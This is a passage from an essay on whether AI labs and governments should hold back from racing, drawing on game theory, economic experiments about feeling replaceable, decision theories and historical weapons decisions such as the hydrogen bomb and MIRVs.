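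Lifland favours a similar plan on a larger scale. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the intention is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want development to resume only as fast as needed to avoid losing the race.

### Asking for a pause together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI that automates AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control it. They said each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down.

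The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, along with Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The statement changes little if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab still does better by racing until somebody enforces an agreement. It could help a lot if they are in a stag hunt. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement helps to create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Each lab then knows that people at the other labs are worried, and that those labs know its own staff are worried too. This raises p, the probability each lab assigns to the others slowing down. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

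### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Several labs already base their safety policies partly on what others do. OpenAI's April 2025 policy lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework said that the company's adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

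These clauses create a positive slope, which can spread carelessness as well as restraint. Suppose three labs have equally strict safeguards and each may relax them if any other does. One careless release can then lower the standard at all three. Raising it again is harder if each lab waits for every competitor to act. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' precautions has this problem, because the promise applies only when every competitor with a highly capable model can show that it has contained the risk.

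A lab could make the response more even by promising to match the strictest safeguards that any close competitor adopts, for as long as the competitor keeps them. The lab would still need to limit the burden it accepts, since a competitor might adopt a precaution that is much harder for others to follow. Anthropic's 14-day wait would be a fairly easy place to start, because a rival could adopt it without cancelling a training run or agreeing on what counts as a pause.

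## When everyone reasons the same way

A lab can match its competitors' restraint only after it has seen some. Labs often have to decide at the same time as their competitors, so they rely on what they expect the others to do. If every lab expects the others to build something, they may all build it, which would make all their expectations correct.

### An expectation that makes itself true

Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous system. One system is enough to do the damage, and every developer then loses 100 units, whoever built it. A developer that builds one gains 20 units. All ten would therefore prefer that nobody built one.

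Let P be the chance that at least one of the other nine builds. A developer that abstains expects to lose 100P. A developer that builds loses 100 for certain but gains 20. Building is better when

20 − 100 > −100P

which means when P is above 0.8.

If nobody else is going to build, P is 0, and a developer that built would lose 80 units for nothing. If everyone else is going to build, P is 1, and a developer that abstained would lose 100 units instead of 80. As in the stag hunt, "none build" and "all build" are both stable, because no developer gains by changing its decision alone. When all ten build, each can truthfully say that the others would have done it anyway, but the same claim is false when none build, even though the developers, the technology and the possible losses are the same.

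Restraint is more fragile in a large group. If there are two developers, each builds only if it thinks the other is more than 80 percent likely to. If there are ten, each needs to think only that every rival is about 16 percent likely to build, because the chance that at least one of the nine will is then about 80 percent. The fear that a rival will build can also be mistaken, as Rotblat later decided his fear of a German bomb had been.

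If even one developer would build regardless, perhaps because it doesn't believe in the danger, then P is 1 for everyone else and the argument is true. Anyone who makes the argument should therefore be able to name a rival that would go ahead even if it expected nobody else to. If the rivals would build only because they expect the speaker to, the speaker is helping to make the argument true.

The model exaggerates how little abstaining achieves when everyone else builds. In practice, more builders usually mean more harm, or the same harm sooner, so abstaining can still do some good.

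### The mouse experiments

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment in which people could take money in exchange for the death of a mouse. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46 percent of the 124 people who decided alone accepted €10 or less. Other participants were buyers or sellers, and if a buyer and a seller agreed on how to split €20, the seller's mouse died. With one buyer and one seller, 72 percent of sellers accepted the money. With seven buyers and nine sellers, 76 percent did.

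The University of Bonn's press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), reports Falk's view that people in large markets could tell themselves, "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." But this excuse can't explain most of the increase, because a seller who faced a single buyer could have saved the mouse by refusing, and 72 percent of those sellers still accepted. Adding competitors who could take a seller's place raised the share by only four points.

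Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir found a simpler explanation in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020). The people who decided alone had chosen once, while the traders had ten rounds and counted as accepting if they accepted in any round. They varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Instead of a mouse's life, participants could give up a donation of 60 Swiss francs that would pay for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows the share who gave it up for 10 francs or less.

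| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition made a large difference, but bargaining made almost none (the gap between 69.4 and 74.5 percent is not statistically significant). Because either bargainer could save the donation by refusing, this experiment doesn't directly test replacement. It does remove the best-known evidence that markets in general make people less moral.

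### Groups of eight

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested replacement more directly. They put 128 people into groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Everyone chose at the same time whether to take €10, and if even one person took it, all eight mice died. In these groups 58.6 percent took the money, compared with 46.0 percent of people who decided alone about one mouse. Every group lost all its mice. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

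People who thought their choice was unlikely to decide the outcome took the money much more often. Even so, 17.9 percent of those who were certain that their choice made no difference refused the money.

The result was similar with a charity for children with cancer. Among people who decided alone, 39.7 percent kept €10 instead of having €15 go to the charity. In groups of eight, 58.3 percent kept the €10, even though one person doing so was enough to cancel the group's €120 donation. The groups then learned the results and played an unexpected second round, in which the share rose to 70.8 percent. It barely changed among people who decided alone.

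Participants had greatly overestimated their influence in the first round. Given how people actually chose, the chance that all seven other members would give up the money was about 0.2 percent. Experience made their beliefs more accurate and led them to choose more selfishly.

Another 240 people chose in turn and could see what earlier members of their group had done. Once someone had kept the money and so destroyed the donation, about 95 percent of those who followed kept the money too. In the first round, 43.3 percent of those who went first kept the money, a rate close to that of people deciding alone. The other 17 gave it up, but the donation survived in only two of their groups. In the second round, 76.7 percent of those who went first kept the money.

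Falk and colleagues explain these choices with a model like the one of the ten developers. People take the money if it is more than the sum that would make up for the deaths, multiplied by the chance that their own choice decides whether the mice die. Falk and colleagues estimate that the average participant would have needed about €71 to make up for the death of eight mice, though this depends on assumptions about how that sum varies. The mice died even though each participant was paid at most €10.

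The model can have more than one stable outcome, but Falk and colleagues estimate that this group had only one, in which almost everyone who weighs consequences takes the money. Even if participants had at first expected others to refuse, that expectation would not have lasted, because too many of them were willing to take the money whatever the others did. Those participants are like the developer that builds regardless of what other developers do.

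### Changing what people expect

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, changed people's expectations directly. They set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. When each person could make at most three trades, the groups made 78.3 percent of the possible trades. When anyone could make all 15, so that others could make any trade that one person refused, they made 99 percent. In those markets 83 percent of people tried to make trades that left buyer and seller only €0.20 to share. When the same people decided alone, only 9 percent would cancel a donation for €0.20.

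In a further experiment, Ziegler and colleagues told some traders about an earlier session in which nearly everyone had tried to trade at a certain point, and told others about a session in which nobody had. At that point, 70 percent of the first movers who heard about the busy session tried to trade, compared with 44 percent of those who heard about the quiet one. This is the clearest evidence that people act on the belief that others will replace them, and by doing so they become the replacements that other people expect.

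After taking part in these markets, people underestimated how much others cared about the donations. They had seen others trade because they felt replaceable, and mistook this for selfishness. A group could get stuck in "all build" this way, since each round makes its members look more selfish to one another than they are.

Social norms may limit the effect. Bartling and Özdemir concluded in 2017 that participants did not use the replacement excuse when a norm condemned the selfish act. Without such a norm, participants were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do it instead. In the version published in 2023, Bartling and Özdemir say only that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm has this effect.

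The traders in Ziegler and colleagues' study broke their own norm against cancelling donations. They rated cancelling as socially inappropriate, to about the same degree, under every set of rules. But on average they rated it only "somewhat" inappropriate, and they could see other people doing it in trade after trade. A norm probably restrains people better when it is strong and they can see others following it.

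In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) asked 2,414 Germans to make choices such as whether to take an €85 flight from Munich to Paris or a €110 train journey with much lower emissions. They kept the choices the same and varied only the description. Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might, while others read that their seat might stay empty. Both statements led more people to choose the flight, and the one about the empty seat had the larger effect. The statements imply opposite things about what other people will do, so participants can't simply have been estimating the replacement rate. Many seem to have wanted a reason to take the cheaper option, and either statement gave them one.

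Being replaceable may also make people less willing to support a rule that binds everyone. *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) compared markets with one consumer and markets that two consumers shared. Total emissions were higher in the shared markets. Support for a carbon price was five percentage points lower there, but only when revenue went into the general state budget.

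### Playing against a copy

In all these experiments, people could treat the others' choices as facts to estimate. But if other people reason the same way I do, my own choice is evidence about theirs. Decision theorists disagree about whether that evidence should affect what I do.

A common example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. In the earlier version with two labs, each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a lab that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If the two labs are identical and have the same information, they will make the same decision even though they can't communicate.

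In causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice count. My choice doesn't affect my copy's, and racing earns me one unit more whatever the copy chooses, so by this theory I should race. The copy reasons the same way, so we both race and get 1 each.

In evidential decision theory, I judge a choice by how good I should expect the outcome to be, given that I have made it. If I slow down, I can be sure my copy has too, and I get 3. If I race, I get 1, so I should slow down.

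Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the theory of AI safety, proposed functional decision theory in 2017. In this theory, a decision is the output of a procedure, and the right decision is the output that would have the best results everywhere the procedure runs. Two calculators that add the same numbers show the same total, although neither affects the other. Similarly, my copy and I run the same procedure, and the results are better if its output is "slow down".

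Evidential and functional decision theory differ when an act and an outcome are correlated for some reason other than similar reasoning. Imagine that smoking is harmless, but that a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Under evidential decision theory, it seems I shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that I have the gene. Some defenders of the theory reply that anyone who notices the desire already has that evidence. Under functional decision theory, as under causal decision theory, I may as well smoke, because whether I have the gene doesn't depend on what my decision procedure outputs.

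In his *Scientific American* column in 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that perfectly rational players in identical positions would cooperate. He thought they would realise that they must all reach the same answer, and would then pick the answer that is best if everyone picks it. He called this *superrationality*. To test it, he asked 20 friends to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and each choice would count against all 19 other players. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while someone who defected against a cooperator would get $5 and the cooperator would get nothing.

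Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. If all of them had cooperated, each would have earned $57. The friends were in identical positions and had every reason to think about one another's reasoning, but they still made different choices.

### How much correlation it takes

In the ten-developer example, my abstaining prevents the harm only if the other nine abstain too. If each of those nine independently has a one-half chance of abstaining, the probability that they all do is (1/2)⁹, or about 0.2 percent. If all ten of us have to make the same choice, nobody builds whenever I abstain.

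Real cases fall in between. Suppose there is a chance c that all ten settle the question by the same reasoning and reach the same answer, which is equally likely to be "build" or "abstain". Otherwise they choose independently. If I abstain, the chance that the other nine have too is

c + (1 − c)/512

An evidential decision theorist would use this figure, but a causal decision theorist would ignore what my choice reveals about the other nine and use the overall probability that they all abstain, which is c/2 + (1 − c)/512.

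| Chance of shared reasoning (c) | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% |

Even a 10 percent chance of shared reasoning raises the evidential figure about fiftyfold and the causal figure more than twenty-five-fold. The causal figure rises because the nine others' choices are correlated with each other, which makes it more likely that all nine abstain and the outcome depends on me. So people who reject evidential decision theory still have a reason to care about correlation.

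The two theories disagree most when the shared answer is probably "build". If that answer is 90 percent likely to be "build" and everyone reasons alike, the causal figure is 10 percent and the evidential figure is still 100 percent. So causal decision theorists who expect one another to build will build, while evidential decision theorists who are sure that they all think alike will not.

For two labs in the prisoner's dilemma, let a be the chance that the rival slows down given that I do, and b the chance that it slows down given that I race. An evidential decision theorist should slow down when

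3a > 4b + (1 − b)

which means when a exceeds b by more than one third. Against an exact copy the difference is 1, and against a lab whose choice has nothing to do with mine it is 0.

### Whether real labs are alike enough

The gap between a and b differs from the reaction slope, which measures how a rival responds to what it sees. To estimate the gap for two labs, we would need cases in which each decided without knowing what the other was doing. We would also have to exclude the effects of outside influences they shared. For example, if chips get cheaper and both labs speed up, their choices match, but neither lab could have made chips more expensive by choosing differently.

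Leading labs have a lot in common. Their researchers read the same papers and move from one company to another. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each made some of their safety commitments depend on what competitors do. But each could read what the others had published, so they may have copied one another rather than reached the same conclusion independently.

Labs facing similar offers have sometimes chosen differently. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic refused its terms, and Palantir took over work on Project Maven after Google gave it up. Companies also differ in how much money they need, how dangerous they think AI is and what they know about their own unreleased models. A gap of one third between a and b would be hard to defend on this evidence.

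Governments are probably even less alike. Each has its own aims and secret estimates of the other side, and decides only after a long argument among officials who disagree. Two governments can both say "they won't stop, so we can't" and still be unlikely to change their minds together.

William MacAskill, the philosopher who made the case about replaceable jobs, has a deeper objection to functional decision theory. He doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It could be doing the same sums in a different notation, or different sums. If the answer is unclear for calculators, it is much less clear for two companies with different boards, investors and staff.

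Causal decision theorists object, more basically, that two labs' choices can be correlated without either influencing the other. Suppose two labs privately run the same safety test. If one slows down because the result is alarming, that is a sign that the other has seen something alarming too. But a lab with a reassuring result can't make its rival's result worse by slowing down. The philosopher David Lewis called choosing an action for what it indicates rather than what it causes "an irrational policy of managing the news". Functional decision theorists accept the objection in the case of the test, but reject it when two labs actually decide by the same procedure.

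Shared reasoning can also lead everyone to race. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each began as a supposedly better alternative to existing labs, and the founders of each could think of their own lab as the exception. Anyone who finds the argument "we would be more careful, so we should build" convincing should expect other founders to find it convincing too, and should judge the argument by what happens when they all act on it.

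Hofstadter described a puzzle in which 20 people can each send a telegram, and one of them wins a fortune only if exactly one telegram arrives. If they all decide to send one, or all decide not to, nobody wins. Without talking, the best they can do is each send one with probability 1/20, and then exactly one telegram arrives only about 38 percent of the time. If it would be best for one careful lab to continue while the rest stop, the labs will have to agree on which one, because reasoning the same way won't reliably lead exactly one of them to continue.

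Individual researchers may be more alike than their employers. Thousands of them have similar training and face similar choices, and 1,171 people at AI companies signed the July statement on pacing. A researcher deciding whether to join a collective refusal can reasonably treat their own willingness as a sign that others are willing. Still, researchers with similar views can choose differently. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger, but one of them stayed at Anthropic and the other left.

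### Choosing what you would want everyone to choose

Other theories support similar restraint even if people's choices don't match. Under Immanuel Kant's test, an act passes only if you could will that everyone acted on the same principle, whether or not you expect them to.

Kant's test clearly rules out the principle "build whenever it pays", since a developer would not want everyone to follow it. The test is less helpful with "build only if somebody else otherwise would", because ten developers could all follow that principle and either all build or all abstain. It rules out their all building only if it also rules out making the principle conditional on what others would do. Glover found a similar difficulty in asking "what if everyone did that?"

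The economist John Roemer expressed a version of Kant's idea mathematically and called it Kantian optimisation. In an ordinary economic model, each person picks the best action given what the others do, whereas in Roemer's model each person picks the action they would most like everyone to take.

Suppose ten identical labs each choose a speed x. A lab gains 10x − x²/2 from its own speed, and each unit of speed at any lab costs every lab 0.8 units in added risk. A lab that takes the others' speeds as given counts only the 0.8 that its own extra speed costs it, and chooses x = 9.2. When all ten do this, each ends up with about −24, which is worse than if none of them had started. A Kantian optimiser asks what would happen if everyone went at speed x. Each lab would then get

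10x − x²/2 − 8x

which is highest at x = 2, where each gets 2. When labs differ in size, Roemer has each one ask whether it would want all of them to change their efforts by the same proportion.

Roemer's optimisers hold back because they think they should share the burden, and they need to trust that enough others will do the same. They don't think their restraint will make others hold back, or even that it is evidence that others will. If a lab's trust is mistaken, and it goes at speed 2 while the other nine go at 9.2, it ends up with about −50 instead of −24. The other nine gain about 52 between them from the lower risk, which is twice what the slower lab loses, but that lab bears the whole loss.

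It is uncertain how many people would act like this. Falk and colleagues note that Kantians might behave in a group exactly as they would alone, and estimate that about 14 percent of their participants followed a rule whatever the consequences. That was far too few to save the mice in their experiment, since one person in eight was enough to kill them all. The same share could help much more when risk rises gradually with speed, because then every lab that slows down lowers the risk a little.

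## What happened when states held back weapons

A lab that holds back seldom learns what its rivals would have done if it hadn't. Governments deciding whether to build weapons had the same problem, but historians have since read some of their rivals' files. For five of these decisions, we can ask whether a rival was going ahead anyway, how soon, whether it changed course because of what the other side did, and what the government would have lost by abstaining.

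### The atomic bomb

President Franklin Roosevelt shared Joseph Rotblat's fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and he made the American project a top priority in 1941. In a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, who had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, called that fear "false" because Hitler was not doing what Roosevelt suspected.

Rotblat had doubts from the time he arrived at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying he stayed because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut". Towards the end of 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its project long before, and he resigned. In *Retrospective*, a tribute published in Science, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the American project on moral grounds.

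Rotblat had almost no chance to influence anyone by leaving. According to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash movement of scientists, security officials accused him of spying, his belongings disappeared on the train, and the authorities forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, could publish his reasons for leaving Anthropic to an audience of millions.

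Roosevelt's decision was still reasonable given what he knew. Even a small chance that Hitler would be the only leader with the bomb made not building it look extremely dangerous. The same argument is harder to make for continuing after late 1944, when Germany was no longer a rival in the race for the bomb. By then the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan, and hardly anyone else left the project.

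The American bomb also changed what the Soviet Union did. According to a 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies had also obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible. Stalin restarted nuclear research that year but gave it few resources, and progress was slow.

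Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb immediately after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Holloway thinks Stalin did not expect a war soon, but feared that the Americans would use their nuclear monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, after following the American approach with help from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Stalin would probably have built a bomb eventually, since his project had started before Hiroshima. But the bombing made the project urgent and proved that it could succeed, and the American work gave his scientists a design to copy.

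### The hydrogen bomb

In 1945 most American atomic scientists expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years to build an atomic bomb. The Soviets tested one a little over four years later, but the test still shocked officials in Washington. Some officials and physicists wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", which they thought could be 1,000 or more times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb also fuses light ones and has almost no upper limit on its size.

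The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to build the hydrogen bomb. On 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that an intensive effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years, but advised against making one. Six members wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to develop the bomb. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other countries to make the same pledge.

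The six had considered that the Soviet Union might go ahead anyway. They replied that an American hydrogen bomb wouldn't prevent that, and that the United States could answer an attack with its large stock of atomic bombs. In the terms used here, they accepted that ρ might be high but thought K was small.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, answered that American restraint would not prevent others from developing the bomb and that a Soviet monopoly would be "intolerable". President Harry Truman agreed. On 31 January 1950 he met for seven minutes with his three advisers on the question. Bundy repeats an account in which Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman said, "we have no choice."

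Truman had asked whether a rival could build a hydrogen bomb, but not how soon, or what would happen if it built one first. Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories, tried to answer those questions 25 years later in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York 1975). He assumes that the United States holds back, that this does not change what the Soviet Union does, and that the Americans keep improving their atomic bombs, as Oppenheimer's committee had recommended.

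In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. Its yield was about 400,000 tons of TNT, slightly less than that of an atomic bomb the United States had tested the year before. York expects the Americans would have detected this test and started a crash programme of their own, with better computers and more experimental results than they had in 1950. He compares two possible outcomes with what actually happened.

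| | First large US hydrogen bomb | First large Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the worst case, the United States might have tested its hydrogen bomb five months after the Soviet Union. York thinks this would hardly have mattered, because a country typically needs several years after a successful test to build many weapons, and the United States could produce more of them than the Soviet Union. It would also have had its atomic bombs in the meantime.

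Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, believed Truman had decided "in the very nick of time". He pointed out that the first Soviet fusion test came less than a year after the American one. But the Soviet bomb, tested in 1953, used a different design that could not produce explosions as large as the American one's. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, puts the gap between comparable designs at three years.

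York's most probable case depends on the Soviet Union being slower without American tests to learn from. Soviet records largely support him. Goncharov, who worked on the 1955 bomb, writes in *The Race Accelerates* that Soviet leaders put off any new decision on a hydrogen bomb until Truman announced his. A committee discussed the matter within four days, and the government ordered the bomb on 26 February 1950.

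American tests helped Soviet physicists again in 1954. They had just abandoned one of their two main designs and were finding that the other, which they had tested in 1953, could not be made much more powerful. When they heard about an enormous American explosion that March, they realised that an effective design existed and that it couldn't be either of theirs. They concluded that it must have two stages, with an atomic bomb compressing a separate package of fusion fuel. By the end of April they had worked out how to use the atomic bomb's radiation to do this.

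An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that the tests also revealed essential information through their fallout. Goncharov instead writes that Soviet physicists learned mainly that the problem could be solved. Either kind of knowledge would have helped the Soviet Union catch up.

The Soviet Union had begun studying the hydrogen bomb before 1950, however. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* traces the theoretical work back to 1945 and describes a 1948 government order to find out whether such a bomb was possible. Andrei Sakharov thought of the design for the 1953 bomb in autumn 1948. But spies' reports about American research had prompted much of this early work too.

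Sakharov dismissed the idea that Stalin would have agreed to hold back. In his memoirs, he wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have carried on. Holloway has similar doubts because of Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality", according to a notice of his book in Amok Dispatch. Sakharov was not a neutral judge. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* notes that he remained convinced all his life that his work on the bomb had been necessary. But he knew the people involved, and his view fits what we know of Stalin.

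Sakharov and York can both be right. Both of York's cases assume that Stalin would not have reciprocated American restraint. Even if Stalin had wanted the bomb just as much, he could have got it later, because his physicists would have had fewer American results to learn from. A rival's reaction slope can therefore be positive even if the rival has no wish to show restraint.

Bundy accepts York's technical argument but not his political one. If Truman had held back and the Soviet Union had then seemed to make a breakthrough, Truman would have suffered enormous political damage, even if holding back had done the country little harm.

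Bundy thinks Truman made the right choice between the two options he was given, but should have had a third. The United States could have proposed a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, based on Fermi and Rabi's idea. Nobody could be sure that a design worked without testing it, and other countries could detect a large test from far away, so the ban would not have needed inspectors on Soviet territory, whom Stalin would never have accepted. Each side could have continued its theoretical work and resumed testing if the other cheated.

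This would have been a conditional pause, but it had to begin before anyone had a working bomb. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, saw this in 1952 and privately urged the government not to miss the chance. By then the first test had too much support to stop. Bundy claims that nobody studied the idea of a ban or put it to Truman, though he doesn't claim that Stalin would have accepted one. He blames this neglect partly on secrecy, since only a few people knew about the debate, and partly on the hostility between the two camps.

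### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. The programme was substantial. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a research laboratory in Maryland, a testing site in Utah and a factory in Arkansas that loaded germs into bombs and spray tanks. The Soviet Union had an advanced programme too.

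In 1972 the two countries and many others signed a treaty banning such weapons, but it included no inspections. The Soviet Union soon began a large secret expansion, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

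The Soviet expansion doesn't show that Nixon was wrong to end the American programme. To judge his decision, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the American programme had continued. The Soviet Union already had biological weapons before 1969, while the United States still had them. If it would have expanded its programme either way, the harm from that expansion doesn't count against Nixon's decision.

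The United States also lost little by giving up biological weapons. They are slow and hard to control on a battlefield, and the United States could deter a biological attack by threatening to use nuclear weapons. Nixon reasoned this way, according to his speechwriter William Safire. Matching the Soviet programme would have given the country another way to retaliate, but would not have better protected it from disease. Protection required vaccines and detectors, which Nixon's policy still allowed.

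If the United States had continued its secret field trials, it would also have kept improving a technology that was more useful to its weaker enemies. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* finds it plausible that American planners feared that hostile poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". A country with thousands of nuclear weapons has little to gain from a cheap alternative, and much to lose if others learn how to make one.

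A stronger objection is that American restraint might have *caused* the Soviet expansion, because the weapons became more valuable to the Soviets once the Americans had none. In the formula, that would make R negative. But Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans were hiding their programme more carefully. If most Soviet officials thought this, they were trying to keep up with an American programme that no longer existed, much as Roosevelt had raced against a German bomb.

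Soviet leaders might have cheated even if they had believed Nixon. But their disbelief suggests that his main problem was that he couldn't prove what he had done. The United States could have offered inspections of its former weapons sites, and pressed for the same in return, without making any more weapons.

### Missiles with several warheads

In the 1960s American engineers developed multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The United States deployed them on land in 1970 and on submarines in 1971. *The Origin of MIRV* dates the first Soviet deployment on land to 1975, while Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, dates it to 1974. The Soviet Union was therefore four or five years behind on land.

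The United States built MIRVs partly to get past Soviet missile defences, since several warheads are harder to shoot down than one. A declassified study in the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* shows that American planners also expected MIRVs to improve the country's ability to strike first, by hitting more Soviet missile and air bases.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences, which removed much of the first reason for MIRVs, overcoming those defences. Both countries deployed them anyway. *MIRV* (1976), a declassified history, reports that American analysts wondered why the Soviet Union was paying for so many warheads when it had no extensive American defences to overcome. The same question applied to the United States, since the treaty limited Soviet defences too.

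MIRVs make it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. If every missile carries a single warhead, an attacker that fires all its missiles will destroy only about half of the other side's. If every missile carries ten, it can destroy nearly all of the other side's missiles with 200 of its own and keep 800 in reserve. Each country then has to worry that it will lose its missiles unless it fires them first.

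The Soviet Union had larger missiles, so it could fit more warheads on each. By the mid-1970s the United States had about 2,200 warheads on its land-based missiles, according to Podvig. The Soviet Union had caught up and was adding about 500 a year. Americans began to worry about a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet first strike could destroy their missiles on the ground. Podvig doubts that the window ever existed, but the fear of it influenced American policy for years.

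The United States had therefore helped to create a threat to its own missiles. Accounts differ on why the two countries did not agree to a ban, which might have prevented this. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador at the time, wrote that the Americans made little effort to discuss one because in 1970 they had MIRVs ready, while the Soviet Union had not even begun testing them. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, calls this more straightforward than the account of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, who said that the Soviet side had ignored American hints about a ban.

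The formal proposals of April 1970 each protected the advantage of the country that made them, which suggests that neither government tried very hard to agree on a ban. The Americans offered to ban testing and deployment, but insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, which they could expect the Soviets to refuse. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let them catch up with American technology.

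*Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center working paper, describes a fight within the American government over a MIRV ban, which had supporters in the State Department and opponents in the White House and the Pentagon. Nixon and Kissinger hoped that MIRVs would restore American superiority, but they misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would develop its own. The paper calls their decision to go ahead with MIRVs "self-defeating".

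In 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought through the implications of "a MIRVed world" more carefully. Arms Control Wonk (2016) argues that he probably had not overlooked them, and that everyone involved knew the number of warheads would rise sharply. By 1983 Kissinger wanted to eliminate multiple warheads, according to *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

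I think the American deployment probably sped up the Soviet one by giving Soviet leaders a strong reason to hurry. It also ended the best time for a ban, when neither side had deployed anything and the Soviet Union had not begun its tests. But the Soviet Union had good engineers and large missiles, and would have had its own reasons to want more warheads. If the United States had held back without an agreement, it might have gained no more than a few years' delay.

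### Cuts without a treaty

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. Bush did not make these steps conditional on a Soviet response, but he asked Mikhail Gorbachev to do the same.

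Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar cuts to Soviet artillery shells, short-range missiles and naval weapons. He also announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests. The two leaders had signed a treaty on long-range weapons that July, after nine years of negotiations. This time they had no written agreement, and each could start at once with whatever was easiest to withdraw.

Gorbachev had his own reasons for acting quickly. Some of his officials had tried to overthrow him in August, and several Soviet republics were breaking away with nuclear weapons on their territory. Both governments feared that someone would lose control of a warhead. Bush's offer made it easier for Gorbachev to withdraw the weapons without seeming weak, but he might have withdrawn some of them anyway.

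Bush was not giving up much either. The American artillery shells and short-range missiles were mainly meant to stop a Soviet invasion of West Germany. By September 1991 Germany had reunited and the Soviet Union's military alliance had dissolved, so these weapons had few plausible targets left.

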